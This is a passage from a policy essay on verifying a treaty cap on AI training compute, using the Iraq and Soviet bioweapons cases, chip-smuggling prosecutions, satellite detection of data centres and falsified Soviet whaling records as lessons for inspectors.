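The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years. Over five years the hospitals would have used at most 1,000 kg, leaving 38,000 kg with no plausible medical purpose. Hospitals normally buy packs of up to a kilogram because medium spoils quickly once opened, but these shipments came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. The order also left out the types that hospitals used most.

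Inspectors found about 22 tonnes of the medium in storage, which left 17 tonnes unexplained. Iraq said it had bought too much by mistake and had sent the missing medium to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed it and the records after the war. By this account, none of it had gone to Baghdad or any other region without riots. The hospitals that had supposedly lost their supplies never received replacements, even though tonnes of the same medium were in storage.

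The mistake did not appear to be isolated either, because UNSCOM learned of further bulk purchases in 1989 and 1990. The health ministry had also kept buying small packs through its own import office, including a few kilograms of two types only months after the other agency had imported more than two tonnes of them. Iraq produced documents to support its story, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

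UNSCOM had confronted Iraq with its conclusions in February 1995, and in April it told the Security Council there was a high risk Iraq had used the medium to make weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted to an offensive programme and to large-scale production at Al Hakam, but denied putting anything into weapons.

The accounts made Iraq's story untenable, but sanctions gave Iraq a reason to change it. UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) reports that in May, Iraq's deputy prime minister offered to discuss the biological programme if UNSCOM declared the chemical and missile files closed. A country that wasn't losing its oil income might have kept denying everything.

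The rest came out after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes for years, defected to Jordan on 7 August. Iraq blamed him for hiding information and invited UNSCOM back. On 17 August it withdrew the "full, final and complete" disclosure it had handed over less than two weeks earlier, and admitted filling bombs and missile warheads. Three days later UNSCOM took possession of a large cache of documents.

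### The limits of a material balance

UNSCOM could make this calculation because it had a reliable figure for what Iraq had bought. If inspectors get that figure from the state they are inspecting, the accounts can balance and still be false. UNSCOM warned in 1999 that many of its totals for other weapons rested on Iraq's own declarations. It declined to present a balance for biological weapons as a whole because it had no firm figures for production or destruction.

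A state can also falsify the middle terms of the equation. Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons and records in 1991, so it could attribute almost any shortfall to that destruction. It asked regional health departments to sign fake receipts for the missing medium. After the July admission, UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had adjusted its production figures to account for the right amount of medium. Inspectors who publish the exact size of a gap therefore help the other side invent figures that explain it. They would do better to ask for a complete account before revealing what they know.

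A country can also get around this method by producing the material itself. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), an American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, found that the country had decided in the 1990s to make its own growth medium. The group had no direct evidence that Iraq used this medium for weapons, but inspectors who counted only imports would have missed it. Drafters who plan to track AI chips this way would face the same problem with a country that makes its own.

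The method can also suggest weapons that no longer exist. The missing 17 tonnes showed that Iraq had lied about its past, but were weak evidence of what it still had. American and British leaders cited unexplained weapons material in their case for war in 2003, but the Iraq Survey Group then found no biological weapons stockpile. Iraq had apparently destroyed its weapons in 1991 and couldn't prove it. Unexplained material is a good reason to inspect further, but the amount doesn't show how much a state is hiding.

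### Would inspectors have caught the Soviet programme?

The table compares how outsiders learned about the two programmes. For the Soviet Union, the detection lag (the time from the start of a violation to its discovery) begins in March 1975, when the convention took effect.

| Method | What it contributed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Press reports and intelligence on Sverdlovsk | Strong suspicion of a leak from a military laboratory | About a year after the outbreak |
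| Mapping of victims and wind | The place and date of the leak, but not the purpose of the work | 13 years to gain access, 15 to publish |
| Pasechnik's defection | A credible inside account, and grounds for diplomatic pressure | Over 14 years after the convention took effect |
| Visits to four Biopreparat sites | Support for Pasechnik's account, but no admission | 15 months after Pasechnik defected |
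| Alibek's debriefing | A picture of the whole of Biopreparat | About 17 years after the convention took effect |
| Material balance in Iraq | Proof that the civilian explanation was false, and a partial admission | Nearly four years after biological inspections began |
| Hussein Kamel's defection | Admission of filled weapons and more sites, and a cache of documents | Under two weeks |

Sceptics of inspection can point to Al Hakam. If a plant in a defeated country could pass for an animal feed factory while UNSCOM was inspecting it, a superpower with genuine medical institutes could surely have deceived inspectors whose visits were arranged in advance. The Soviet government would have shown them civilian sites, kept them away from secret rooms and invoked military secrecy everywhere else. Russia did much the same in the 1990s, even though it was poor and wanted Western help.

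But the 1991 visits suggest otherwise, because the hosts had time to prepare and controlled what the visitors saw, yet couldn't make large, expensive facilities look like ordinary civilian ones. The visiting experts had Pasechnik's account to guide them, and without it they might have chosen other sites or failed to recognise what they saw. Hiding a programme with dozens of sites also takes many more consistent lies than Iraq told. Regular declarations of equipment, staff and purchases would have given inspectors records to compare, and material balances might have exposed discrepancies, much as they did in Iraq.

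A right to investigate unusual outbreaks would probably have helped most. In April 1979, an outside team in Sverdlovsk could have examined patients and attended autopsies. The team's doctors would have found that victims had inhaled anthrax, which the government's story about contaminated meat couldn't explain. The Soviet government might well have refused the team entry, but it would have had to do so openly while people were dying, instead of publishing journal articles that outsiders couldn't check.

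Routine inspections alone would therefore probably not have proved the Soviet breach, but together with a right to investigate incidents they might have raised strong suspicion several years earlier. Since neither would have replaced the defectors, a compute treaty should plan for people like Pasechnik by giving staff a confidential channel to the inspectorate and obliging members to offer asylum to those who use it. A secret training project would probably employ far fewer people than Biopreparat, so each potential informant would matter more.

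### The protocol that failed

Yeltsin's admission and the discoveries in Iraq persuaded many governments that the convention needed verification, and from 1995 its members negotiated the protocol that the United States rejected in July 2001. The chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, wrote a compromise text that provided for visits to factories and biodefence sites and would have let a new organisation investigate suspected breaches.

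The United States objected first that the protocol would not catch cheats, because a state could hide weapons work at an undeclared site or pass it off as civilian work at a declared one. American officials also feared that visitors would learn drug companies' trade secrets and weaknesses in American defences, and that other countries would use the protocol to attack export controls on biological equipment.

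Supporters answered that the aim was to make cheating harder and riskier, and to give governments a way to resolve doubts before they became accusations. Nobody, they said, had promised certain detection. Hosts could restrict what visitors saw, and chemical companies had operated under international inspections since 1997 under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some added that the United States had itself pressed for weaker visits and was now criticising them as weak.

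The American argument about detection was partly right. The visits in Tóth's text were much milder than UNSCOM's inspections, and even those had taken years to expose Iraq's programme. But this was a reason to strengthen the protocol, and the United States offered no stronger text. Most other governments had been willing to accept Tóth's compromise.

### The convention in 2026

The members formally returned to verification only in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the group's latest meeting, in Geneva in August. Delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report. But the group works by consensus, so one government can block the rest, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions.

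Verification is one of the issues still unsettled. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but in August American delegates were still questioning the words "legally binding". India wanted any arrangement to treat all members equally. Even if adopted, the draft would set up another group to discuss verification, not create inspectors, and delegates were still arguing over that group's agenda and whether anything it discussed could bind states.

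The working group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December, and a conference of all members will consider the results in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding", but he remained optimistic that they would reach one.

Accusations of treaty violations remain unresolved. Since 2021 the US State Department has said in its compliance reports that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme. Russia accuses the United States of military biological work in laboratories abroad, and has pressed in the working group for members to declare such laboratories. Both countries deny the accusations against them. No inspectorate exists to visit either country's sites, so other governments have to rely on their own intelligence or on whichever side they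 trust more.

The Biological Weapons Convention was written without inspections, and its members have not added them in more than 50 years. A promise to negotiate verification later would therefore be worth very little in a compute cap. Once the treaty is in force, every member already has whatever protection it offers, and those with something to hide can block any change by withholding consent. Drafters should put the inspection rules in the original text and delay the treaty's entry into force until inspectors have visited the declared sites of each state whose ratification it requires.

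## Counting chips and finding undeclared data centres

Inspectors can visit only the data centres they know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, divide the enforcement of a compute cap into three tasks: keeping new chips from being diverted, finding existing chips that are hidden, and stopping anyone from misusing chips that inspectors already monitor. Inspectors at declared sites handle misuse, while the other two tasks determine how many of the world's chips they can monitor.

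Tracking new chips successfully makes the search for hidden ones easier. If no chip can be diverted after the treaty takes effect, the hidden stock can't grow, and it will shrink as chips wear out. Inspectors then have to look only for chips that were already hidden on that date.

### Counting chips at the factory

Few companies handle an AI chip before it reaches a data centre. TSMC makes most of the processors, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to them. TSMC then joins processor and memory in one package, a step that no other firm performs at a comparable scale. Server makers build the packages into machines and ship them to customers.

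The packaging plant is probably the best place to count chips, because inspectors can check its figures against deliveries of memory. Suppose, for illustration, that memory makers deliver 8 million stacks for a chip that uses eight. The plant should report about a million finished chips, minus an allowance for breakages. If it reports 900,000, about 100,000 chips need explaining. UNSCOM used similar accounting for Iraq's growth medium, but here the figures would come from companies in several countries, which would all have to agree on a false total to hide any chips.

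A count at TSMC would miss the chips that China makes for itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. China would therefore have to admit inspectors to its chip factories. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any factory that inspectors can't track must stop production.

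Koopmanschap and Barten think today's supply chain would let members track new chips. Nobody can yet build a factory for frontier AI chips in secret, and there are few enough factories that members could halt production if tracking failed. Chips are more likely to disappear later, when brokers and freight companies handle them. Seven of the eight proposals the researchers compared include a register of chip locations, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade.

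### How many chips exist

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data to put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier chips. The number matches Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025 in H100-equivalents, so it measures computing capacity, not physical chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to named companies. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

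That last figure is very rough. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April its researchers found they had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. This had inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, as much as the entire amount supposedly missing.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mostly counts a chip when its vendor records the sale, which may happen when the chip reaches a server assembler, weeks or months before anyone switches it on. It leaves out unsold stock. Epoch AI had matched about 15% of the world total to particular buildings, although it had looked only for large ones.

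The stock has grown a lot since. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grew at that rate, it would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips, twice the amount thought to be missing at the end of 2025.

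Most of this compute belongs to a few companies, so counting it is more practical than the totals suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it at the end of 2025. Customs records show that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The US and Chinese governments could therefore count roughly four-fifths of the world's AI compute within their own borders.

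### Smuggling under American export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have got many past the controls. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a December 2025 case in which a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty to exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified the shipping papers. Prosecutors also allege that another defendant's workers replaced Nvidia's labels with an invented company's.

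A much larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers while posing as their final user. At least $510 million worth allegedly went on to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025. When auditors came to count the servers, the defendants allegedly showed them thousands of non-working replicas. Before a government inspection, a camera recorded two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the fakes.

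EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that one of the three, a Taiwanese broker, pleaded guilty in November. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty and the third defendant is still at large. On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth defendant. They allege he used his companies to hide that orders were for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

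Court cases show only the smuggling that someone discovered. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways. The first adds up the public allegations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, then allows for false or overstated claims and assumes that about a quarter of all diversion had come to light. This gives 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each one sold, which gives 700,000. Combining the two gives 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

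The central estimate equals about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. It depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, which the researchers based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The total of public allegations may be too high because it may count some chips twice. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up almost nine-tenths of that total, and Epoch AI treated them as separate, but the December charges connect them.

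Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares customs records for 2024–25, in which China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Countries sometimes record the same shipment differently, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that studies illicit networks, found diverted chips in just six months of public records and thinks the true volume is almost certainly higher than what it found.

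A compute treaty might let through fewer smuggled chips than these controls have. Reselling smuggled chips is legal in China, but China would have to suppress the trade if it joined a treaty. American controls also used to let exporters ship chips to countries such as Malaysia without a licence. Since 19 November, exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil have needed a licence unless the buyer is American, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. But these smugglers were mostly private brokers, and a government that chose to cheat could do far more.

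The replicas also show that counting boxes and reading serial numbers isn't enough. Inspectors should pick servers at random, switch them on and give them a calculation that only the genuine chips could finish in time. Even if only a tenth of the servers in a warehouse were fake, the chance of a random sample of 30 containing no fakes would be:

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

### How outsiders find a data centre

Analysts can recognise large data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW), nearly all of which turns into heat, and removing that heat usually requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Few American commercial buildings that small have a cooling tower, so one that does looks unusual.

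The signs fade quickly as sites get smaller. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. By contrast, the largest site that Epoch AI knew of held about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, and the record has been doubling every seven months.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable and that smaller ones are much harder to find. They base this figure on one open study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to classify satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Intelligence agencies may well be able to find smaller sites. But newer chips do more computation per watt, so a 10 MW site can now hold more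 than 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Searching a whole country is also harder than classifying a set of pictures. Suppose a country has a million large buildings, ten of which are secret data centres, and the program wrongly flags one ordinary building in a hundred. Inspectors would have to investigate about 10,000 false alarms.

Electricity records can shorten that list. A data centre draws almost the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run steadily, and the American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines. Smaller data centres are harder to pick out, because a site with 100 H100-equivalents draws 100 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary American businesses each draw a similar amount. Inspectors need the electricity companies' help, and a site that generates its own power won't appear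 in their records.

Builders, technicians and suppliers may know what satellites and electricity meters miss, much as Pasechnik knew about Biopreparat. The broker who pleaded guilty in the Super Micro case has agreed to give prosecutors information and testimony if asked. Smaller sites are again harder to detect because they employ fewer people and leave fewer permits and sales records.

All of this is harder when the owner is trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors then couldn't fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They use the missing H100-equivalents, about a million, as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

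### Low caps and small sites

How small a site inspectors need to find depends on the cap. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the time a site needs to reach the cap is:

days = cap ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400)

The table gives the results for the range of caps in the draft treaties.

| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Satellite detection if nobody hides the site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
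|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Infeasible | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Unreliable | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly works | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Works | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

A strict cap forbids training runs that could be done at sites too small to find. A site with 1,000 chips could reach the strictest proposed cap in a month, and satellites would probably miss it. Its chips would cost about $31 million at the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, and any government and many companies could afford that. The same site would need 79 years to reach the loosest cap, but that cap restricts few of today's training runs.

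Drafters can also start from how much warning they want. One chip performs about 1.26 × 10²² operations in a year. If a breach at a hidden site is to take at least a year, inspectors have to find every site larger than:

cap ÷ (1.26 × 10²²)

That comes to about 80 chips for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, 8,000 for 10²⁶ and 80,000 for 10²⁷. Inspectors could therefore police a cap of about 10²⁶ FLOP with satellites alone, provided nobody was hiding data centres. Satellites would not be enough for long if the cap fell by a factor of three each year to keep up with better algorithms, because the smallest site inspectors had to find would drop from 8,000 chips to about 2,600 after one year and 900 after two.

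These figures somewhat exaggerate the danger from small sites. A secret project would also involve experiments, failed attempts and skilled staff, all of which take time and give people more chances to notice it. Even so, inspectors can't count on finding a small site before it finishes a training run, so a treaty with a low cap has to depend mainly on counting chips, with the search for buildings as a backup.

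In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret data centres. They point out that chips in several places may be able to work together, so the size of any one building may mean little.

The count would have to be nearly complete, though. If it covered 99% of 20 million H100-equivalents, it would still miss 200,000, enough to fill 200 sites with 1,000 each. Most of the missing chips would probably belong to owners with no interest in training a banned model, but inspectors wouldn't know which chips those were.

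### An opening declaration with an amnesty

Scher and Thiergart would establish the starting count by having owners report their chips and inspectors visit to check. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly gives each new member 30 days to declare its weapons and the factories that made them. Inspectors could compare the chip declarations with manufacturers' sales records and ask about any differences. Owners should also keep broken chips until an inspector has recorded them so that, unlike Iraq, they can prove what they destroyed.

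Owners of smuggled chips would have good reason to stay silent if they expected to lose the chips or go to prison. An amnesty would remove that reason. For perhaps 90 days, anyone could declare chips without explaining how they got them, and could go on using them under monitoring. After that, having more than a small number of undeclared chips would be a breach, and inspectors wouldn't have to prove what the chips were for.

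An amnesty could reward smugglers and cause a rush to smuggle chips before the deadline. Drafters can prevent the rush by covering only chips delivered before the negotiations became public. They can also limit the amnesty to possession, so that the United States could still prosecute smuggling. Some owners might then stay silent for fear of exposing their suppliers, so the inspectorate should not share declarations with prosecutors. American officials who have spent years on these cases would find this hard to accept, but leaving hundreds of thousands of chips uncounted would be worse.

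States also need a way to correct their declarations. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, and in 2011 its new government declared weapons that the old one had concealed. A compute treaty should treat a voluntary correction much more leniently than an omission that inspectors discover. Otherwise, new governments and embarrassed ministries will continue to hide what their predecessors concealed.

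### The chip registry and consolidation

After the opening count, a registry would record each chip's model, serial number, owner and location. An owner would need permission to move or sell a chip, and the entry would stay open until an inspector confirmed that the chip had arrived or been destroyed. The inspectorate could publish totals for each country but keep exact locations confidential, since companies and armed forces would worry about theft and sabotage.

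Inspectors could eventually check a chip's location remotely. The chip would reply to signals from several servers, and the delay would show the maximum distance between the chip and each server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. That is precise enough to show that a chip has moved from Texas to China, but not to identify the building. MIRI's *Summary* of the study by Scher and Thiergart warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key that identifies a chip and use it to fake the chip's location. Until chips are more secure, inspectors will have to check their locations in person.

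Inspectors would have fewer places to visit if owners had to move their chips into known sites. Only one of the eight proposals, the draft by Scher and colleagues, requires this. Owners could still own their chips and use them remotely, much as OpenAI and Anthropic already rent most of their computers from cloud companies. Inspectors could also cut the power to one large site more easily than to hundreds of small ones.

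Consolidation would burden universities, hospitals and small firms, which own few chips and may have good reasons to keep data on their own premises. It would also give thieves and enemy air forces fewer, more valuable targets. A sensible compromise would require only larger owners to consolidate. Small owners could keep their machines where they are if they registered them and accepted unannounced inspections.

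### What counts as one cluster

A size limit such as 16 H100-equivalents works only if the treaty says which chips belong together. Under Scher and colleagues' definition, inspectors can check for a shared site or fast connections by looking at the equipment. But whether distant chips are working together depends on what they are doing, which the owner can deny. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore proposes adding a limit on total memory to the definition.

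The registry should also add up all the chips that one owner controls, wherever they are. A company with ten chips in each of 50 offices would then have to register all 500.

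## Inspecting declared activity: whaling fleets and data centres

Inspectors can use a registry to find every chip, but not to learn what its owner is doing with it. Whaling regulators similarly knew which factory ships the Soviet Union sent to the Antarctic, and each fleet had to carry an inspector to enforce the international rules. The Soviet fleets still falsified their catch reports for about three decades.

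### What the fleets killed and what they reported

Soviet whalers killed 534,119 whales and left 178,726 of them out of their reports to the IWC, as Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate in *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014). The estimate draws on declassified industry reports and interviews with former whalers and biologists. Their table of catches gives a slightly smaller gap, 177,130. Most of it arose in the Antarctic:

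| Species | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Blue and pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |

The fleets probably reported fin whales they hadn't caught to explain oil and meat from species they weren't allowed to hunt. These false catches offset some of the unreported ones, so the difference between total reported and actual catches understates the fraud. In the Antarctic, that difference is 152,568 whales, but the unreported catches of all the under-reported species add up to 160,673.

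Nearly all of this happened before the 1982 moratorium. The fleets broke older rules, including catch limits, minimum lengths and bans on hunting particular species. The IWC limited the Antarctic humpback catch to 1,250 in 1949 and protected all southern humpbacks in 1963. In the two seasons from 1959 to 1961, two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 of them, and shore stations in Australia and New Zealand had to close for lack of whales.

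False reports also led the IWC into a bad decision. In the North Pacific, Soviet whalers killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales but reported males instead. The IWC concluded that hunters were taking too many males and lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to take the smaller females. The Soviet fleets had already severely depleted the females. A treaty body that adjusted a compute cap using developers' unchecked figures could make a similar mistake.

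### Production targets and the ministry's inspectors

Soviet planners gave each fleet a yearly target for the weight of its catch. Crews earned a 25% bonus for meeting the target and 60% for beating it by a fifth (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, *Soviet Illegal Whaling*, 2011). Planners often set the next year's target at whatever the fleet had just achieved, so crews had to keep killing more whales to beat it. A carcass counted towards the total even if it was rotten and the crew threw it overboard. The planners ignored the IWC's limits and usually also ignored their own scientists' warnings that stocks were collapsing.

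The ministry that ran the fleets also appointed and paid the inspectors. The inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok* wrote in 1967 that their main task was "assisting with fulfilment of the State plan targets", along with reducing violations. They could rarely do both. In 1966, the fleet killed 6,006 whales, 4,391 of them illegally, and still missed its target.

Some inspectors did object. In 1968 one of them asked the captain of the *Vladivostok* fleet to stop killing bowhead whales, a protected species, and cabled Moscow. The captain carried on for two weeks before the ministry ordered him to stop. The inspector's report listed 869 whales killed illegally that season, for which the ministry imposed 91 fines on 21 people. The fines totalled 1,540 roubles, less than half of what an average whaler earned in a year.

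The fleets' internal records were mostly accurate. Biologists filled in a "whale passport" for each animal. The inspector and a senior engineer then "cleaned" the data for foreign readers by deleting records of protected species, nursing mothers and whales that were far too short. Staff were supposed to burn the passports after a few months, but the biologist Dmitry Tormosov secretly kept more than 57,000 of them, which scientists later used to reconstruct the true catch.

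The Soviet ministry kept accurate figures because it needed them to run the fleets and study the stocks. An AI developer also needs accurate records to schedule jobs on its chips and pay its bills. Inspectors should therefore ask for these working records and compare them with the summary the developer prepares for the treaty body. Keeping two consistent sets of records for thousands of chips would take a lot of work and involve many employees.

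### Four fleets for a quota that two could fill

Foreign governments could have suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding its whaling quota without seeing its records. For three seasons from 1959, it agreed to limit its Antarctic catch to 3,000 Blue Whale Units, the common unit of the time, or 20% of the total. In that time it expanded from two Antarctic fleets to four, although two could easily have filled the quota. Its real share of the catch in the 1962–63 season was 34%.

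Other whaling countries may have assumed, reasonably, that the Soviet Union's state-run industry didn't mind wasting money, but there were other signs of misreporting. Researchers marked whales by firing numbered metal tags into them. Soviet fleets returned two tags that had been fired into humpbacks, but reported finding them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. A committee of scientists found the Soviet figures so erratic that it left most of them out of its analysis. One of its members, Sidney Holt, recalled the Soviet captain Alexey Solyanik telling him that the committee "should not waste too much time" on the figures.

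Nobody raised a formal objection. Norwegian whalers suspected the truth, but their government feared that an accusation would drive the Soviet Union out of the agreements. The IWC had no procedure for members to report each other's violations, so each country reported only its own.

A compute treaty should require its inspectorate to compare capacity with declared use every year and to ask for an explanation of any large mismatch. Suppose a company runs 50,000 chips but declares very little training and has few customers. It may have a good reason, such as a new product that failed. If the inspectorate had to ask about every such case, no government would need to risk a diplomatic quarrel by making the first accusation.

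### Observers from other countries

In the mid-1950s Norway proposed putting foreign observers on factory ships, but the scheme did not begin until 1972. The Soviet Union caused much of the delay. At first its delegates refused to discuss observers while some whaling countries were outside the convention. They later wanted other countries to ratify an agreement on quotas, then asked for a larger quota, and at one point said that only citizens of communist countries could observe Soviet ships. A secret Soviet report from 1961 put the illegal share of the Soviet Antarctic catch at 60% and warned that the fleets would lose all of those whales if observers came.

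In 1963 the five Antarctic whaling countries signed the *Agreement Concerning An International Observer Scheme for Factory Ships*. Each government could nominate one observer for every foreign fleet, so Norway could have had someone aboard each Soviet factory ship. Observers would have answered to the IWC and had access to all catch records, but they would have had no power to stop the hunt. The agreement expired after the 1965–66 season without operating.

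By 1972 most whaling countries other than Japan and the Soviet Union had given up Antarctic whaling, and the new scheme put each of the two countries' observers on the other's ships. Japan was buying whale meat from the Soviet fleets at the time. In *Implications of SC/61/IA 20*, Brownell, Ivashchenko and colleagues call it a major failing that observers came only from the partner country, which had an interest in the catch.

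In 2009, the former Soviet whale biologist Yuri Mikhalev and two colleagues told the IWC how one fleet, the *Sovetskaya Ukraina*, had falsified its catch records. The crew might kill three minke whales and record them as two longer ones. They called the missing animals "green whales", and also recorded "air whales" they had never caught, to make the totals agree. When an illegal whale was on its way to the ship, officers sometimes invited the observer to a cabin for food and a lot of vodka. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that a crew could cut up a carcass in half an hour, and that Soviet fleets killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year.

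Even a sober observer could not have watched everything alone, because the crews processed whales around the clock in two 12-hour shifts. A second Japanese observer might not have helped much, because some of the observers were complicit.

### Did the observers make a difference?

The scheme seems to have ended the largest Soviet frauds, although smaller ones continued. There is also evidence from the Japanese fleets. Until 1972 whalers could not legally kill a sperm whale shorter than 11.6 metres, and few females grow that long. Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016), in *Stretching the truth*, compared Japan's reports from the Southern Hemisphere with the true records that Tormosov had saved from a Soviet fleet:

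| Females of at least 11.6 metres | Before observers (1960–71) | With observers |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese reports | 98.1% of 5,799 | 9.1% of 1,665 (1972–79) |
| True Soviet records | 2.8% of 5,536 | 4.1% of 4,153 (1972–75) |

Both countries hunted in the same waters, so the Japanese figures from before 1972 can't be right. Clapham and Ivashchenko attribute the sudden fall to the observers. But the minimum length also dropped to 9.2 metres in 1972, which removed most of the reason to exaggerate. The observers probably helped, though these figures can't show how much.

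The reported lengths were suspicious even without the Soviet records. Before 1972, Japan reported 88.5% of its females as between 11.6 and 12.0 metres long, just above the legal minimum, a concentration not found in any natural population. *What's the catch* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2015) also found suspicious lengths in the North Pacific, where Japan reported 97.3% of its females as long enough to be legal, while the true Soviet figure was 6.6%. The IWC's scientists had noticed lengths bunching at the minimum by 1964, but the IWC took no effective action.

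Inspectors of data centres can use the same test with little effort. If many developers report training runs of 9.8 × 10²³ FLOP under a cap of 10²⁴, inspectors would know which runs to check most carefully, though some of those developers may have planned to use their full allowance, which is legal.

### DNA from the fish market

The biologists Scott Baker and Steve Palumbi found a way to check whaling without relying on logbooks or observers. In 1993 they bought meat labelled simply "whale" in Japanese markets. They did much of the genetic work in their hotel rooms because of restrictions on taking whale tissue across borders, according to *Evolutionary Trees from the Tabloids and Beyond*. They read part of a gene from each sample and compared it with the same gene in known whales. In their 1994 paper in *Science* they reported fin and humpback whale among the samples, although Japan's research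 permits then covered only minke whales. Some of that meat could have come from old frozen stock or legal imports, so the tests didn't prove recent poaching.

Later tests could identify individual animals. Baker, Steel and colleagues (2010), in *Genetic evidence of illegal trade in protected whales*, examined 13 products from a sushi restaurant in Seoul. One was fin whale meat, and its DNA matched that of meat researchers had bought in Japan in 2007. The chance of two different fin whales matching was about 7 in 100 billion, so someone had almost certainly moved meat from the same whale between the two countries, in breach of international rules.

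The researchers still couldn't tell whether the whale had died in a legal hunt. Japan and Norway each kept a DNA register of whales to be sold, but as of 2010 neither had agreed to share it with an independent body. With access to a complete register, a tester could buy meat anywhere and ask for an explanation of any sample that didn't match it.

A compute treaty could set up a similar register of AI models. Developers would submit a digital fingerprint of each model's weights along with its compute history. Inspectors could then take models from download sites and cloud services and check that each one is registered. Even small changes to the weights completely alter a simple fingerprint, so inspectors would have to allow for them. They would also miss any model that its developer never released, just as market tests missed the carcasses that Soviet crews threw overboard.

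### What inspectors can check at a data centre

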